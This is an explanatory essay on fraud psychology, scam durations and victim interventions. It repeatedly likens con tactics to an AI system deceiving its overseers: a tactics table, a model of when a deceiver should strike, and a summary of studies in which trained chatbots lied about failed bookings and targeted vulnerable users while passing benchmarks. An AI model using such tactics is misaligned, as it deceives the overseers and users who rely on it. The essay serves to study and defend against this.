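In 2023 a senior executive at a British investment company told the Guardian that he had lost his life savings of £300,000 in this way. CryptoGlobe's *UK investment manager reportedly loses 300000 in cryptocurrency scam* (2023), which summarised the story, says a friend introduced the man, who was in his forties, to the cryptocurrency trading app in January. He began with a small test, withdrew money successfully, and then made larger and larger deposits. By July the money was gone. He blamed greed, curiosity and stubbornness.

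He may have been too hard on himself, since a careful investor would try a withdrawal before committing more money. But a fraudulent app was almost as likely to pass that test as an honest one.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The odds that the app is honest, after a successful withdrawal, are

odds before × P(withdrawal works, if honest) ÷ P(withdrawal works, if fraudulent).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest investment apps pay small withdrawals 98 percent of the time, and an investor thinks an app is as likely to be honest as fraudulent. If he assumes that fraudulent apps pay only 5 percent of the time, a successful withdrawal raises his confidence that the app is honest from 50 percent to 95 percent. But if fraudulent apps actually pay 90 percent of small withdrawals, his confidence should rise only to 52 percent. He tested the app properly and reasoned correctly from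 the result, but he started from a wrong assumption about how often fraudulent apps pay, which he never thought to question.

Repeating a small test withdrawal hardly helps, because a swindler who pays the first will probably pay the second and third as well. The investor needs a test that a legitimate app would pass and a fraudulent one would fail. He could look up the company in the regulator's register and call the number listed there, because the swindlers control neither the register nor the number.

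Overseers face the same problem with an AI system's record. A thousand correct results on minor tasks are good evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence of how the system will behave when the stakes are high, if a system that would misbehave then would also have done the minor tasks correctly.

### Taking the money

Once the victim trusts the platform, the swindlers press for larger deposits and claim that an opportunity is about to close. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the account freezes, or a fake customer support agent says the victim must first pay capital gains tax. Oak and Shafiq call the end of contact the "cut". Some victims then go through an "encore", in which the swindlers return, posing as police officers who can recover the money or who accuse the victim of a crime.

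Romance scammers invent a series of crises to get money. In one common version that Whitty describes, the victim pays for the lover's plane ticket, then hears that the lover missed the flight because of a car accident on the way to the airport and now has hospital bills. In another, a supposed soldier in Iraq asks a woman to look after some bags for him. A man posing as a diplomat calls to say that the diplomatic seals are about to expire, and she pays to keep the bags moving. He then tells her that customs officers have x-rayed the bags and found money and gold, which becomes the reason for further payments.

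By now the victim has savings, plans and a relationship at stake. An outsider can finally see strong evidence of fraud, including large transfers to unfamiliar accounts, new loans, and a demand that the victim pay before withdrawing money. But much of the money may already be gone, and victims who have come this far often resist warnings.

### Authority, group ties, scarcity and secrecy

Some tactics turn up at several stages, and in short cons too. In 2006 the foundation that is now the FINRA Foundation, an American organisation for investor education, published an analysis of undercover recordings of investment swindlers' sales pitches. The swindlers used many tactics in a single pitch and adapted them to the listener. FINRA later built its public advice around five of them:

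- the promise of great wealth ("phantom riches")
- claims of expertise or official standing
- the suggestion that other sensible people have already invested
- small favours that the listener will want to return
- scarcity, such as a limited number of shares or a deadline

The recordings are good evidence of what swindlers say when they think the customer is real. They can't show which tactics work, since swindlers may copy one another's habits, and honest salespeople use most of the same methods.

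The evidence on borrowed authority is mixed. In Whitty's interviews, the women all believed they had met a man of standing, such as a general or a successful businessman. Most of the stories also included other characters with official roles. *The Psychology of Scams* (Lea, Fischer and Evans, 2009), a report for Britain's consumer protection agency, found that appeals to trust and authority were among the most consistent features of scams. But the shop names in Wood and colleagues' prize letter made no difference, and Fischer and colleagues found no effect of authority in similar studies. Perhaps a familiar name adds little to a letter, while a caller claiming to be a police officer changes what the listener expects to happen if they refuse. Yu and colleagues' field test fits this explanation but can't confirm it, since every caller claimed to be from an agency.

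People can rely on shared group membership instead of checking a person's claims. In affinity fraud, the swindler belongs to the victim's church, ethnic community or club, or pretends to. Dearden and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between hypothetical investments and found that they gave more weight to religious affiliation than to educational credentials. Members who have already invested then recommend the scheme in good faith, so skill at detecting lies would not help a listener to doubt them. Groups can also discourage members from going to the police.

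Scarcity has the clearest rationale, since it leaves no time to check, but the experimental support is weaker than its reputation suggests. The deadline in Wood and colleagues' letter made no difference either, though a letter, which people can put down, is a poor test of the pressure from a caller who will not let them hang up. In a long con, scarcity usually appears late. A deadline from a new friend would seem odd in the first week, but after three months it may seem like concern that the victim might miss out.

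Secrecy works in a similar way, since it keeps the victim from getting a second opinion. Charlotte Cowles's caller ordered her to tell nobody, but victims of long cons often keep quiet without being told to. Lea and colleagues found that people who responded to scams tended to hide it from family and friends, and they suggest that these people were in a sense also hiding it from their own more rational side. This explanation is speculative, but it would make secrecy a useful warning sign, because someone who doesn't want a sensible friend to hear about a decision may already suspect that the friend would object.

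### Why the messages look ordinary

In *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (2021), the British criminologist and linguist Elisabeth Carter analysed the language of a real romance fraud and found few obvious warning signs, although public advice often tells people to look for red flags in messages, such as poor spelling, threats or sudden demands. The fraudster built up a story first, so that the need for money seemed to follow naturally from it. Carter compares this to how abusive partners use language that sounds caring to gain control of someone. Her study examines one fraud in detail, so it can show that a con may proceed without obvious warning signs but not how often this happens.

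Gressel and colleagues found something similar when they ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used software filters for harmful text, made by Meta, Google and OpenAI. The filters flagged none of the conversations. The companies designed them to catch things like hate speech and harassment, so a detector built for fraud might do better. But the result supports the researchers' explanation that friendly and supportive conversation is harmless when taken piece by piece.

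If so, reading messages one at a time is a poor way to find a long con. The signs are mostly patterns across messages, such as requests that keep growing or excuses that keep accumulating, and events outside the conversation, such as bank transfers.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Researchers often explain fraud with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in full in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to think carefully take the central route, where whether they are persuaded depends on how strong the arguments are. People who are distracted, rushed or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

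In an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), students heard a proposal that their university should introduce a new final examination. Some believed it could begin the next year and affect them, and others believed it was ten years away. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments and whether they came from a school class or a commission of experts. Students who thought the examination could affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and the others mainly to who had made them.

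The model fits short cons well. Daniel, the dentist, was driving and afraid of arrest, so he had little chance to ask why a court would want gift cards. The model also has some experimental support. Kircanski and colleagues (2018) put adults into a strongly positive, strongly negative or calm state, then showed them misleading advertisements. Those who became emotional as intended were more willing to buy the products than those in the calm group. The effect was weaker in people who did not respond emotionally to the procedure, so the comparison depends partly on who was easily stirred.

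Long cons are harder to explain this way. The investment manager had months to think, expert knowledge and his life savings at stake. According to the model, people in these conditions should examine arguments carefully and reject weak ones. But careful examination protects people only if the information they start from is sound. If the app really had produced those gains and paid them out on request, depositing more would have been a reasonable decision. Someone in that position could reason carefully and without error and still lose everything, because the swindlers had supplied false information.

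Lea and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. Victims reported putting more mental effort into analysing scam offers than non-victims. This is not conclusive, since people who throw a letter away have no reason to study it, and the effort may have resulted from the victims' interest rather than caused their belief. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that people fall for scams because they think too little.

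Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased elaboration, in which someone thinks hard but mostly looks for reasons to believe what they want to be true. Love and the prospect of wealth could easily produce that. Langenderfer and Shimp (2001) applied the model to scams in this way, and argued that people who badly want the reward focus on it and miss the warning signs. Whitty pointed out in 2013 that nobody had tested their version. With biased elaboration included, the model can account for a long con, but it no longer predicts much about who will fall for one.

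The two explanations call for different remedies. A pause should help a victim who is thinking shallowly, but a victim who is reasoning well from false information would only use it to go over the same information again. That victim needs a fact from a source the swindler does not control. An overseer who spends an hour on an agent's false summary of its work is in the same position as the second victim.

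### The tactics between an AI system and its overseer

An overseer could face an equivalent of each of these tactics. The last column of the table lists patterns to look for, all of which can have innocent causes. For example, agents often need more access as a task grows, and some deadlines are real. A pattern is therefore a reason to check with an independent source, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

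| Tactic | Effect on the person | Visible sign | Equivalent between an AI system and an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small commitments first | A larger request seems consistent with what the person has already agreed to | Requests grow step by step | An agent asks to read one folder, then the whole drive, then to change files |
| Early payouts | Good experience takes the place of checking | Small successes come shortly before a much larger stake | After a long run of correct minor work, an agent proposes to skip review on a major change |
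| Borrowed authority | The person defers instead of judging | Nobody has confirmed the credentials independently | A report claims that the security team has approved a step, or cites a test that nobody ran |
| Shared group membership | The person extends the group's trust to a stranger | Appeals to common faith, background or values replace evidence | A model stresses that it shares the evaluator's concern for safety when the evaluator asks about a suspicious result |
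| Scarcity | The person has no time to check | Nobody outside the conversation can confirm the deadline | An agent warns that data will be lost unless the overseer approves a command within minutes |
| Secrecy | The person gets no second opinion | The person becomes evasive about the decision | A model suggests leaving an anomaly out of the report, or settling it without a colleague |
| Moving to a private channel | Nobody else can read the conversation | The conversation leaves a monitored platform | Discussion of an approval moves from the logged review tool to a chat that nobody records |

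## How long deceptions run, and whom deceivers spend the time on

A swindler who spends three months on one person can't spend them on someone else. Figures on how long frauds last, and interviews about which targets swindlers give up on, help explain when a long con is worth the time. They also give some reason to think that an AI system could be patient with far more people.

### From hours to decades

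The journalist Charlotte Cowles lost $50,000 within a day to callers posing as Amazon and government staff. In WABC's *Charlotte Cowles says she was convinced to hand over the large sum*, she says the deception unfolded "incrementally over five hours on the phone". Cowles (2024), in *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box*, describes carrying the cash out to the street on an October evening in 2023 with the phone still at her ear. Valeria Haedo, an artist in New York, spent more than three hours on a similar call, according to Michigan Public (2023). A caller posing as a customs officer said he had a warrant for her arrest and invited her to look up his name and department online, which she did, and both checked out.

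Romance scams take much longer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles figures from British banks, counts 6,335 romance scams in 2025, with an average of 9.7 payments each, the highest of the eight types of scam it tracks in which victims make the transfer themselves. Its totals give averages of 3.8 payments for investment scams, 3.2 for scams in which the swindler poses as the police or a bank, and 1.5 for scams involving goods that never arrive.

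Payments in romance scams are small, averaging about £640, compared with £3,900 in investment scams. In 2020 the average romance scam involved 5.7 payments and cost about £7,700. By 2025 it involved more payments but cost less, at £6,200. UK Finance takes the number of payments as a sign that criminals build up trust and usually start with smaller amounts. That is plausible, but an average can't show whether the smaller payments came first. The figures also count accounts rather than people, so a victim who paid from two banks may appear as two cases.

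Much less is known about how long a swindler waits before the first request. Richard Daniels of the British bank TSB told FF News that fraudsters often groom victims for several months, and the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said "weeks or months". These are impressions from people who know the business, and a measured distribution of waiting times would be far more useful.

The median workplace fraud in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 18 months for expense fraud and 24 months for falsified accounts. The report covers 2,402 cases in which people abused their jobs to enrich themselves, all investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body.

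Ponzi schemes last longer still. In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) studied 376 schemes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. They lasted 4.3 years on average, with a median of 3.1. Schemes tended to run longer when the swindler shared a tie such as religion with the investors, or when the SEC named elderly people as prominent victims. Those advertised through mass media ended sooner. Of 329 American schemes that have come to light since 2002, 11 had run for more than 20 years, according to a report summarised by Diligentia Group, an investigations firm.

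These schemes often ended because they ran short of money rather than because a regulator noticed them. The SEC's cases cluster in 2008 and 2009, and Deason and colleagues suggest that many schemes collapsed when investors wanted their money back during the financial crisis.

All these figures come from frauds that someone discovered. Frauds that are still running, or that nobody noticed, have no recorded length, so the true averages are probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

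### How losses grow with time

In the ACFE's cases, the frauds that ran longest also cost the most.

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
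| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Losses from an undetected fraud rise roughly in proportion to time for about the first four years, at around $10,000 a month. ACFE puts the typical rate at $9,400 a month and concludes that each further month a fraud goes undetected costs the organisation that much.

Early detection surely saves money, but the table probably exaggerates how much it would save in a typical case, because the long and short frauds it compares differ in more than length. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $50,000. Long frauds are expensive partly because senior people commit more of them, and senior people steal about three times as much per month.

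Similarly, the AI systems with the widest permissions may also be the hardest for an overseer to check. If so, a deception by one of them would last longer and do more damage each month.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a swindler could take some money from a victim today or a larger sum next week. Waiting has two costs. Money next week is worth slightly less to him than money now, which economists call discounting. The victim may also discover the fraud in the meantime, and then he gets nothing. If *g* is the weekly growth in what he could take, *r* his weekly discount rate and *h* the weekly chance of discovery, another week's wait pays when

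(1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + *r*) > 1.

If a deceiver has a discount rate of 1 percent a week and a 5 percent chance of being discovered each week (both figures are invented), the amount they could take must grow by more than 1.01 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or about 6.3 percent, a week to justify waiting. When both rates are small, this threshold is close to their sum, so a deceiver should wait as long as the amount they could take grows faster than the discount rate and the risk of discovery combined.

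The gain from growing trust easily exceeds that threshold at first, but eventually falls below it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a victim would hand over $1,000 after one week, $2,000 after two weeks, and so on. The amount grows by $1,000 each week, which is a 100 percent increase after the first week but only 6.25 percent after the sixteenth. The swindler therefore does best to take the money after 16 weeks, for $16,000.

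Now suppose the victim's bank and relatives pay closer attention, and the weekly chance of discovery rises to 20 percent. Waiting another week is now worthwhile only if the take grows by more than 26 percent, so the swindler strikes after four weeks, for $4,000. Allowing for the chance that the fraud fails before he strikes, the victim's expected loss falls from about $7,000 to $1,600.

A cap on what one person can give away also shortens the con. If the victim in the original example can't give away more than $10,000 in total, the swindler has no reason to wait beyond the tenth week. But the expected loss falls only from $7,000 to $6,000, because a shorter con is less likely to fail before the end. A cap mainly helps by limiting the worst case, which is a good reason to cap what any one overseer can approve.

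The cap has to apply to the running total, because ten payments of £640 would all pass a £1,000 limit on single transfers. Likewise, a limit on what an agent may do in one approved action achieves little if the overseer can approve fifty in a row.

Some evidence suggests that organisations can raise the chance of discovery. In the ACFE's cases, organisations with a formal channel for reporting suspicions detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, and those that the police brought to the organisation's attention had lasted 24. These comparisons aren't experiments. Organisations with reporting channels probably differ in other ways, and monitoring may pick up the kinds of fraud that are easiest to catch early.

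The model assumes that the swindler waits and then strikes once, which is roughly what happens in romance baiting. It also helps explain why calls like the one to Cowles move so fast, since one conversation with a sensible friend could have ended that fraud at any moment. It fits embezzlement and Ponzi schemes less well. An embezzler takes money all along, and the organiser of a Ponzi scheme can't easily stop, because investors would notice if their payments ended. How long those frauds last depends mostly on how long it takes other people to notice.

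An AI system that planned a deception would have no wages to pay and perhaps no preference for sooner over later. Even with no discounting, though, the threshold in the example falls only from 6.3 to 5.3 percent, because nearly all the pressure to act early comes from the risk of discovery. If the developer were likely to replace the system soon, that would also be a reason to act early, since the system would lose its chance by waiting. None of this applies to a system that has merely picked up manipulative habits in training, because it isn't waiting for anything.

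### Which targets are worth the effort

Swindlers also have to decide whom to spend their time on. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of false positives, which for a swindler are people who take up his time and never pay. His expected profit per person in the population is

*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*.

Here *d* is the share of people who are viable, meaning they would eventually pay if the deceiver worked on them. He approaches a fraction *t* of the viable people and a fraction *f* of the others. Each viable person he approaches brings him a net gain of *G*, and each non-viable person he approaches costs him *C*.

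If he approaches everyone, *t* and *f* both equal 1, and he profits only if *d* is greater than *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). If 1 percent of people are viable, for example, the gain from one victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted approach.

If that fails, he needs to be selective. He can rank people by how promising they look and work down the list. Near the top he finds many viable people for each time-waster, but further down the ratio gets worse. He should stop when the next few viable people bring in just as much as the extra time-wasters cost him. On a graph of *t* against *f*, known as an ROC curve, this is the point where the slope equals

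(1 − *d*) × *C* ÷ (*d* × *G*).

A high number means that he should stop near the top of the list.

As an invented example, suppose one person in a thousand is viable, a victim is worth $2,000 and a wasted approach costs $20. Approaching everyone would lose about $18 per person, and the best slope is about 10. If a wasted approach costs only 2 cents, the best slope falls to about 0.01, and approaching everyone earns about $2 per person.

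How many people this affects depends on how good the swindler's ranking is. One of Herley's rankings places a random viable person above a random other person 90 percent of the time. If each approach costs $20, a swindler using that ranking profits most by approaching about 36 percent of the viable people and 1.5 percent of the others. At 2 cents, he profits most by approaching practically all the viable people and about 95 percent of the others. Nearly two-thirds of the viable people were safe at $20 only because finding them cost too much.

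This is also Herley's answer to the question in his title. In one online collection of scam emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned a different West African country. Sending an email takes little effort, but the correspondence that follows takes a lot. Herley argues that an absurd and notorious story saves the swindler work because sceptical people delete the email. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but many of the new correspondents would back out before paying.

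Herley's explanation may well be right, but he infers it from the model and offers no evidence from swindlers about why they write as they do. They may just copy one another's emails.

### What scam compounds do with doubters

The interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds are better evidence that swindlers select their targets. According to Gressel and colleagues, the workers look for money and for signs that someone will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, quick replies and little scepticism. They drop people who have little money, seldom answer, keep raising doubts or never warm to them. They do most of this sorting before putting much work into the relationship. The compounds reserve the final stage for senior staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

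The compounds open with something ordinary and sort people during the conversation, whereas Herley's emailers supposedly filter them with an absurd story. Coerced labour may make this affordable by keeping the cost of a wasted conversation low. But the interviews don't show how many people the workers drop, and 115 of the 145 insiders were low-level workers who may not have known how well the filtering worked.

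Because swindlers choose whom to spend time on, it is even harder to distinguish how easily people are fooled from how often they become victims. Lonely people may be common among victims partly because swindlers keep working on them. Some doubters may have escaped because a swindler with a quota to meet moved on to someone else, and they might not have held out against one who had time to keep trying.

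AI could make that affordable. Gressel's team interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. In a few pilot projects, one worker used language models to chat with several victims at once. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to going further, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to change this.

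Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that protecting two billion internet users against every possible attack makes no sense, because criminals have to make a profit and most attacks would not pay. He accepts that guarding against everything is appropriate in "high-assurance settings". Oversight of a powerful AI system is surely closer to those settings, since another attempt at deception may take the system almost no time or effort, and what it gains need not be money.

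Herley also imagines dividing the viable people into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different trick. In his example, this cuts the share that a profit-seeking swindler attacks from 34 percent to about 2 percent, because the victims of any one trick are so rare. By analogy, a team of overseers with different backgrounds and methods should be harder to exploit than a uniform one. But this result depends on the cost of each attempt, and a deceiver for whom attempts are nearly free can try all 20 tricks.

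### Models that learned to pick their targets

An AI system can learn to select its targets without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down.

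In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Short background notes suggested that the first group were independent and the second were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the second group made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible.

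Herley's model helps explain why this happened. The AI lost approval when it encouraged a sensible user, and this loss corresponds to *C*, so encouraging everyone would have been a poor strategy. But the AI could tell sensible users from vulnerable ones with almost no effort, which made even a very small vulnerable group worth exploiting.

Standard public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. A careful evaluator who talked to the model would probably also have seen only good behaviour, since it would have treated them like the other 98 percent of users.

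Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the lies. But there the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect than a false claim about a ticket. It asked, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

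No real people took part in these experiments, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. The study therefore shows that targeting can emerge from training, but it doesn't show a model carrying out a long deception.

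A study by Wen and colleagues from the same year partly fills the first gap, because it used human raters. It found that training models on human approval can lead them to mislead raters about whether answers to factual and programming questions are correct.

Paid raters have one protection that users lack. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when raters talk to the model themselves, since the conversation reveals something about them. It would presumably be weaker still for an approver who works with the same agent every day, at least if the agent keeps a memory of their exchanges.

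### When one overseer is enough

In Herley's model, the most gullible people often escape because they are too rare to be worth looking for. But an AI system that deals with a small team of overseers can try to deceive all of them.

Suppose that 20 people can each approve a dangerous action, that the system has a 5 percent chance of deceiving any one of them, and that these chances are independent. The numbers are invented. The chance that it deceives at least one is

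1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

This team will probably fail even though every member is good at the job. Hiring more people with the same power to approve raises the chance of failure, which reaches 87 percent with 40 overseers.

Real overseers share training, tools and habits, so they are not fully independent. If they tend to fall for the same tricks, the chance that at least one fails is below 64 percent, but several are more likely to fail together. That would undermine any rule that relies on a second person's approval.

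The 64 percent figure also depends on the system being able to take a refused request to someone else. If another person assigns each request to a single overseer and a refusal is final, the chance of success falls back to 5 percent. This requires only a record of refusals that every overseer can see.

Reporting helps almost as much, even if the system can choose whom it asks. Suppose half of the overseers who see through the deception report it, and one report ends the attempt. Each time the system approaches someone, it then has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a 47.5 percent chance of being stopped. Its overall chance of success falls from 64 percent to just under 10 percent. In Herley's terms, reporting means the system again loses a lot when an approach fails.

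## Why victims carry on after warnings, and what stops them

A warning helps a fraud victim only if the victim believes it. Hanoch and colleagues describe Mr Lee, an 82-year-old retired engineer and entrepreneur. A woman he had met online told him that they would receive a $15 million inheritance if they married, and in ten weeks he sent more than $900,000 to clear up "paperwork issues". His children found him hardly eating or sleeping, with rotting food in the fridge and his house close to foreclosure over unpaid taxes. They took him to see the president of his bank and an FBI agent, who both tried to tell him that it was a scam, but he believed neither of them. When the woman named a city 1,000 miles away as her home, he set out by car to see her, and stopped only because he had an accident.

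A psychological evaluation found that Mr Lee had early cognitive decline and a high level of depression, which probably made him harder to persuade than most victims. But people without those problems ignore warnings too, for several reasons.

### What keeps victims paying

Sunk costs are money, time and effort that a person has spent and can't get back. They shouldn't affect the decision about whether to make the next payment, but people often carry on so that the earlier spending won't have been a waste.

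The hope of recovering losses is easily confused with the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has £100,000 on a fake trading platform, and "customer support" asks her for £5,000 in tax to release it. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the account is real, she expects paying to bring her £10,000 on average, twice what it costs. Her reasoning about the future is sound except for the 10 percent estimate. She would change her mind if she learned that the chance is zero, but not if she were only advised to forget the money she has already lost.

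For *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (2023), Langton, Preble and colleagues interviewed three victims of mail fraud and two adult children of victims. One victim had kept paying because there seemed to be a slim chance of winning, and said they would have stopped sooner if they had learned there was none. Another suspected fraud but enjoyed daydreaming about the prize too much to stop.

Accepting a warning also means admitting that a series of earlier decisions was wrong and, in a romance scam, losing the partner. In real cases, the wish to be consistent is hard to separate from sunk costs, because both grow with every payment.

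Isolation keeps warnings from reaching the victim. Ruchika Tandon, a neurologist at one of India's top hospitals, transferred about $300,000 to callers who had convinced her she was under criminal investigation. They made her take leave from work and kept her under constant surveillance, so her colleagues had little chance to notice anything. Emma Fletcher, a researcher at the FTC, argues in FINRA's *The Latest Research* (2024) that people in this position need someone outside the fraud to talk them out of it.

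Swindlers also prepare victims for the outsiders they can't keep away. If a swindler has told a victim that the bank will ask awkward questions and try to stop the payment, the bank's questions seem to confirm that he knows what he is talking about. The bank's warning is then much weaker evidence against him than if it had come as a surprise.

Shame can isolate victims even when the swindler does nothing to isolate them. The victims Langton and colleagues interviewed had told few people or nobody, some because they were embarrassed and some because they didn't want anyone to talk them out of it. In a later survey of people who had received a letter about their payments to mail scammers, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters had not discussed the experience with anyone.

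### Repeat victims

Some people pay for years. *Using Scammers' Data* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) counted payments in the seized mail-fraud databases that DeLiema also used to compare age groups. Sixty-two percent of victims paid more than once, and 8.8 percent paid more than 20 times. A small minority of victims accounted for most of the losses.

In these records, people who answered fake sweepstakes letters paid more often over time, but the amounts barely changed. They sent $24 on average the first time, $22 the second and $25 after the twentieth, while the average gap between payments fell from 201 days after the first to 20 days after many. If sunk costs were the main reason they kept paying, we might expect larger payments over time. The pattern looks more like gambling than like an attempt to rescue an investment, and some victims did compare it to playing at a casino.

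The pattern also has more ordinary explanations. Scammers set the fee in their letters, and they sell the names of people who pay, so each payment brings more letters. People who reached a twentieth payment may also have paid often from the start. If so, the shrinking gap between payments is little evidence of how any one person changed.

*Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021), by the FINRA Foundation and AARP, draws on interviews with experts, victims and victims' families. According to a summary by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, chronic victims seldom question their own behaviour, and family and friends are unlikely to dissuade them. The study uses the Fogg Behavior Model, in which people act when they have the motivation, the ability and a prompt at the same moment. It is hard to change the motivation of someone who expects a fortune,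 but a bank can temporarily remove their ability to pay. The study therefore concludes, based on expert judgment rather than a measured effect, that some of the best places to intervene could be where the money changes hands (quoted in Investment Executive's *Why protecting repeat fraud victims is no easy task*).

### Letters to people who are already paying

Project Sunbird, run by the police and the consumer protection agency in Western Australia, looks for victims in records of money sent to five West African countries. Staff first remove transfers that seem legitimate, such as business payments and money that African residents send to relatives, according to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*. They then write to the sender's household, and if the payments continue, they write to the sender by name.

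WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* reports that 4,708 warning letters had been sent since 2013. In 2014–15, 78 percent of recipients stopped sending money in the three months after a first letter, and 72 percent were still classed as having stopped after further monitoring. Among people who ignored the first letter and were sent a second, the figures were 62 and 50 percent.

These numbers look excellent, but the project had no comparison group, unlike an American trial by Langton and colleagues. When the US Postal Inspection Service finds an address that mail scammers use to collect payments, it holds the envelopes sent there and eventually returns them to the senders. The researchers randomly divided 2,253 senders' addresses into three groups. One group received a letter explaining that they had paid a scam and how to recognise others. Another received the same letter, a brochure and four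 further mailings, two weeks apart, which encouraged them to see themselves as "fraud fighters". The control group received no warning, only their own envelope with a return-to-sender sticker (Langton and DeLiema, 2025, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*). The researchers then looked for new payments from these addresses in the mail that inspectors held over the next four months.

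| Group | Addresses | Paid again within four months |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| Several mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The full set of mailings had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.029 in the journal version, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), but the single letter did not. Sending the full set to about 20 households would stop one of them from paying again within four months. Some of the mailings arrived during those months, so the effect may fade once the mailings stop.

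About 71 percent of the control group, who received no warning, did not pay again, almost the same as the 72 percent who stopped after Sunbird's first letter. The comparison is rough, because people in romance scams differ from people who post $24 to a fake sweepstakes, and American inspectors could count only the payments they intercepted. Still, many of Sunbird's recipients might have stopped without a letter.

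Others may have found another way to pay. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre in Queensland notes that swindlers had begun asking victims to send money through other countries, or through Australian accounts whose owners often didn't know they were helping. Reported losses to relationship scams in Western Australia fell from A$10.9 million to A$4.9 million in a year, and WA ScamNet partly credits Sunbird. But the number of people reporting buying and selling scams, which the project didn't address, also halved.

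The American trial offers some reason not to give up on chronic victims. Among people who also appeared in the scammers' old records, 31.6 percent of the control group paid again, compared with 25.6 percent of those who received several mailings.

Sunbird's detectives also visit victims at home. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* reports plans to see 20 people in one town who had sent A$76,684 to Africa between them. According to WA ScamNet, the detectives show victims real examples of the methods swindlers have used on other people. This could work where a general warning fails, because someone who recognises their own love letters in another person's case learns something the swindler wanted to hide. No controlled trial seems to have tested this approach.

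### Warnings at the moment of payment

A warning on the payment screen reaches victims just before they send money, whereas a letter may arrive when they aren't thinking about the fraud. In *Mental States* (2022), Wen and colleagues (not the team that studied human raters) asked fraud victims in interviews how they had viewed any warning on the payment platform. They argue that victims interpret a warning in light of what they already believe is happening. When they tested different versions, warnings worked best if they appeared before a suspicious payment and referred to it directly. For example, "The current transaction is highly likely to be deceptive" worked better than "Beware of fraud".

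The more effective wording is usually untrue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a bank's software flags 60 percent of fraudulent payments and 0.5 percent of honest ones. In a million payments, it flags 60 fraudulent ones and about 5,000 honest ones. Nearly 99 percent of the customers who see the warning are making honest payments, and they will learn to click past it.

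*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, a report by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator on scams in which victims make the transfer themselves, suggests showing fewer warnings and saving them for risky payments. That should reduce warning fatigue, but even a perfectly timed warning leaves the decision with the victim, and the scammer may have told the victim to expect it.

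### Holds, questions and trained staff

A bank can go further and hold the payment until the customer has spoken to someone. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, examined how six firms had handled 60 confirmed romance frauds, with losses from £100 to £428,249. Its report, *Combating romance fraud* (2025), found that victims had misled their bank in 42 percent of cases, often under the fraudster's influence, and that one had supplied fabricated documents. In 15 percent of cases, the customer had already been defrauded while with the same firm.

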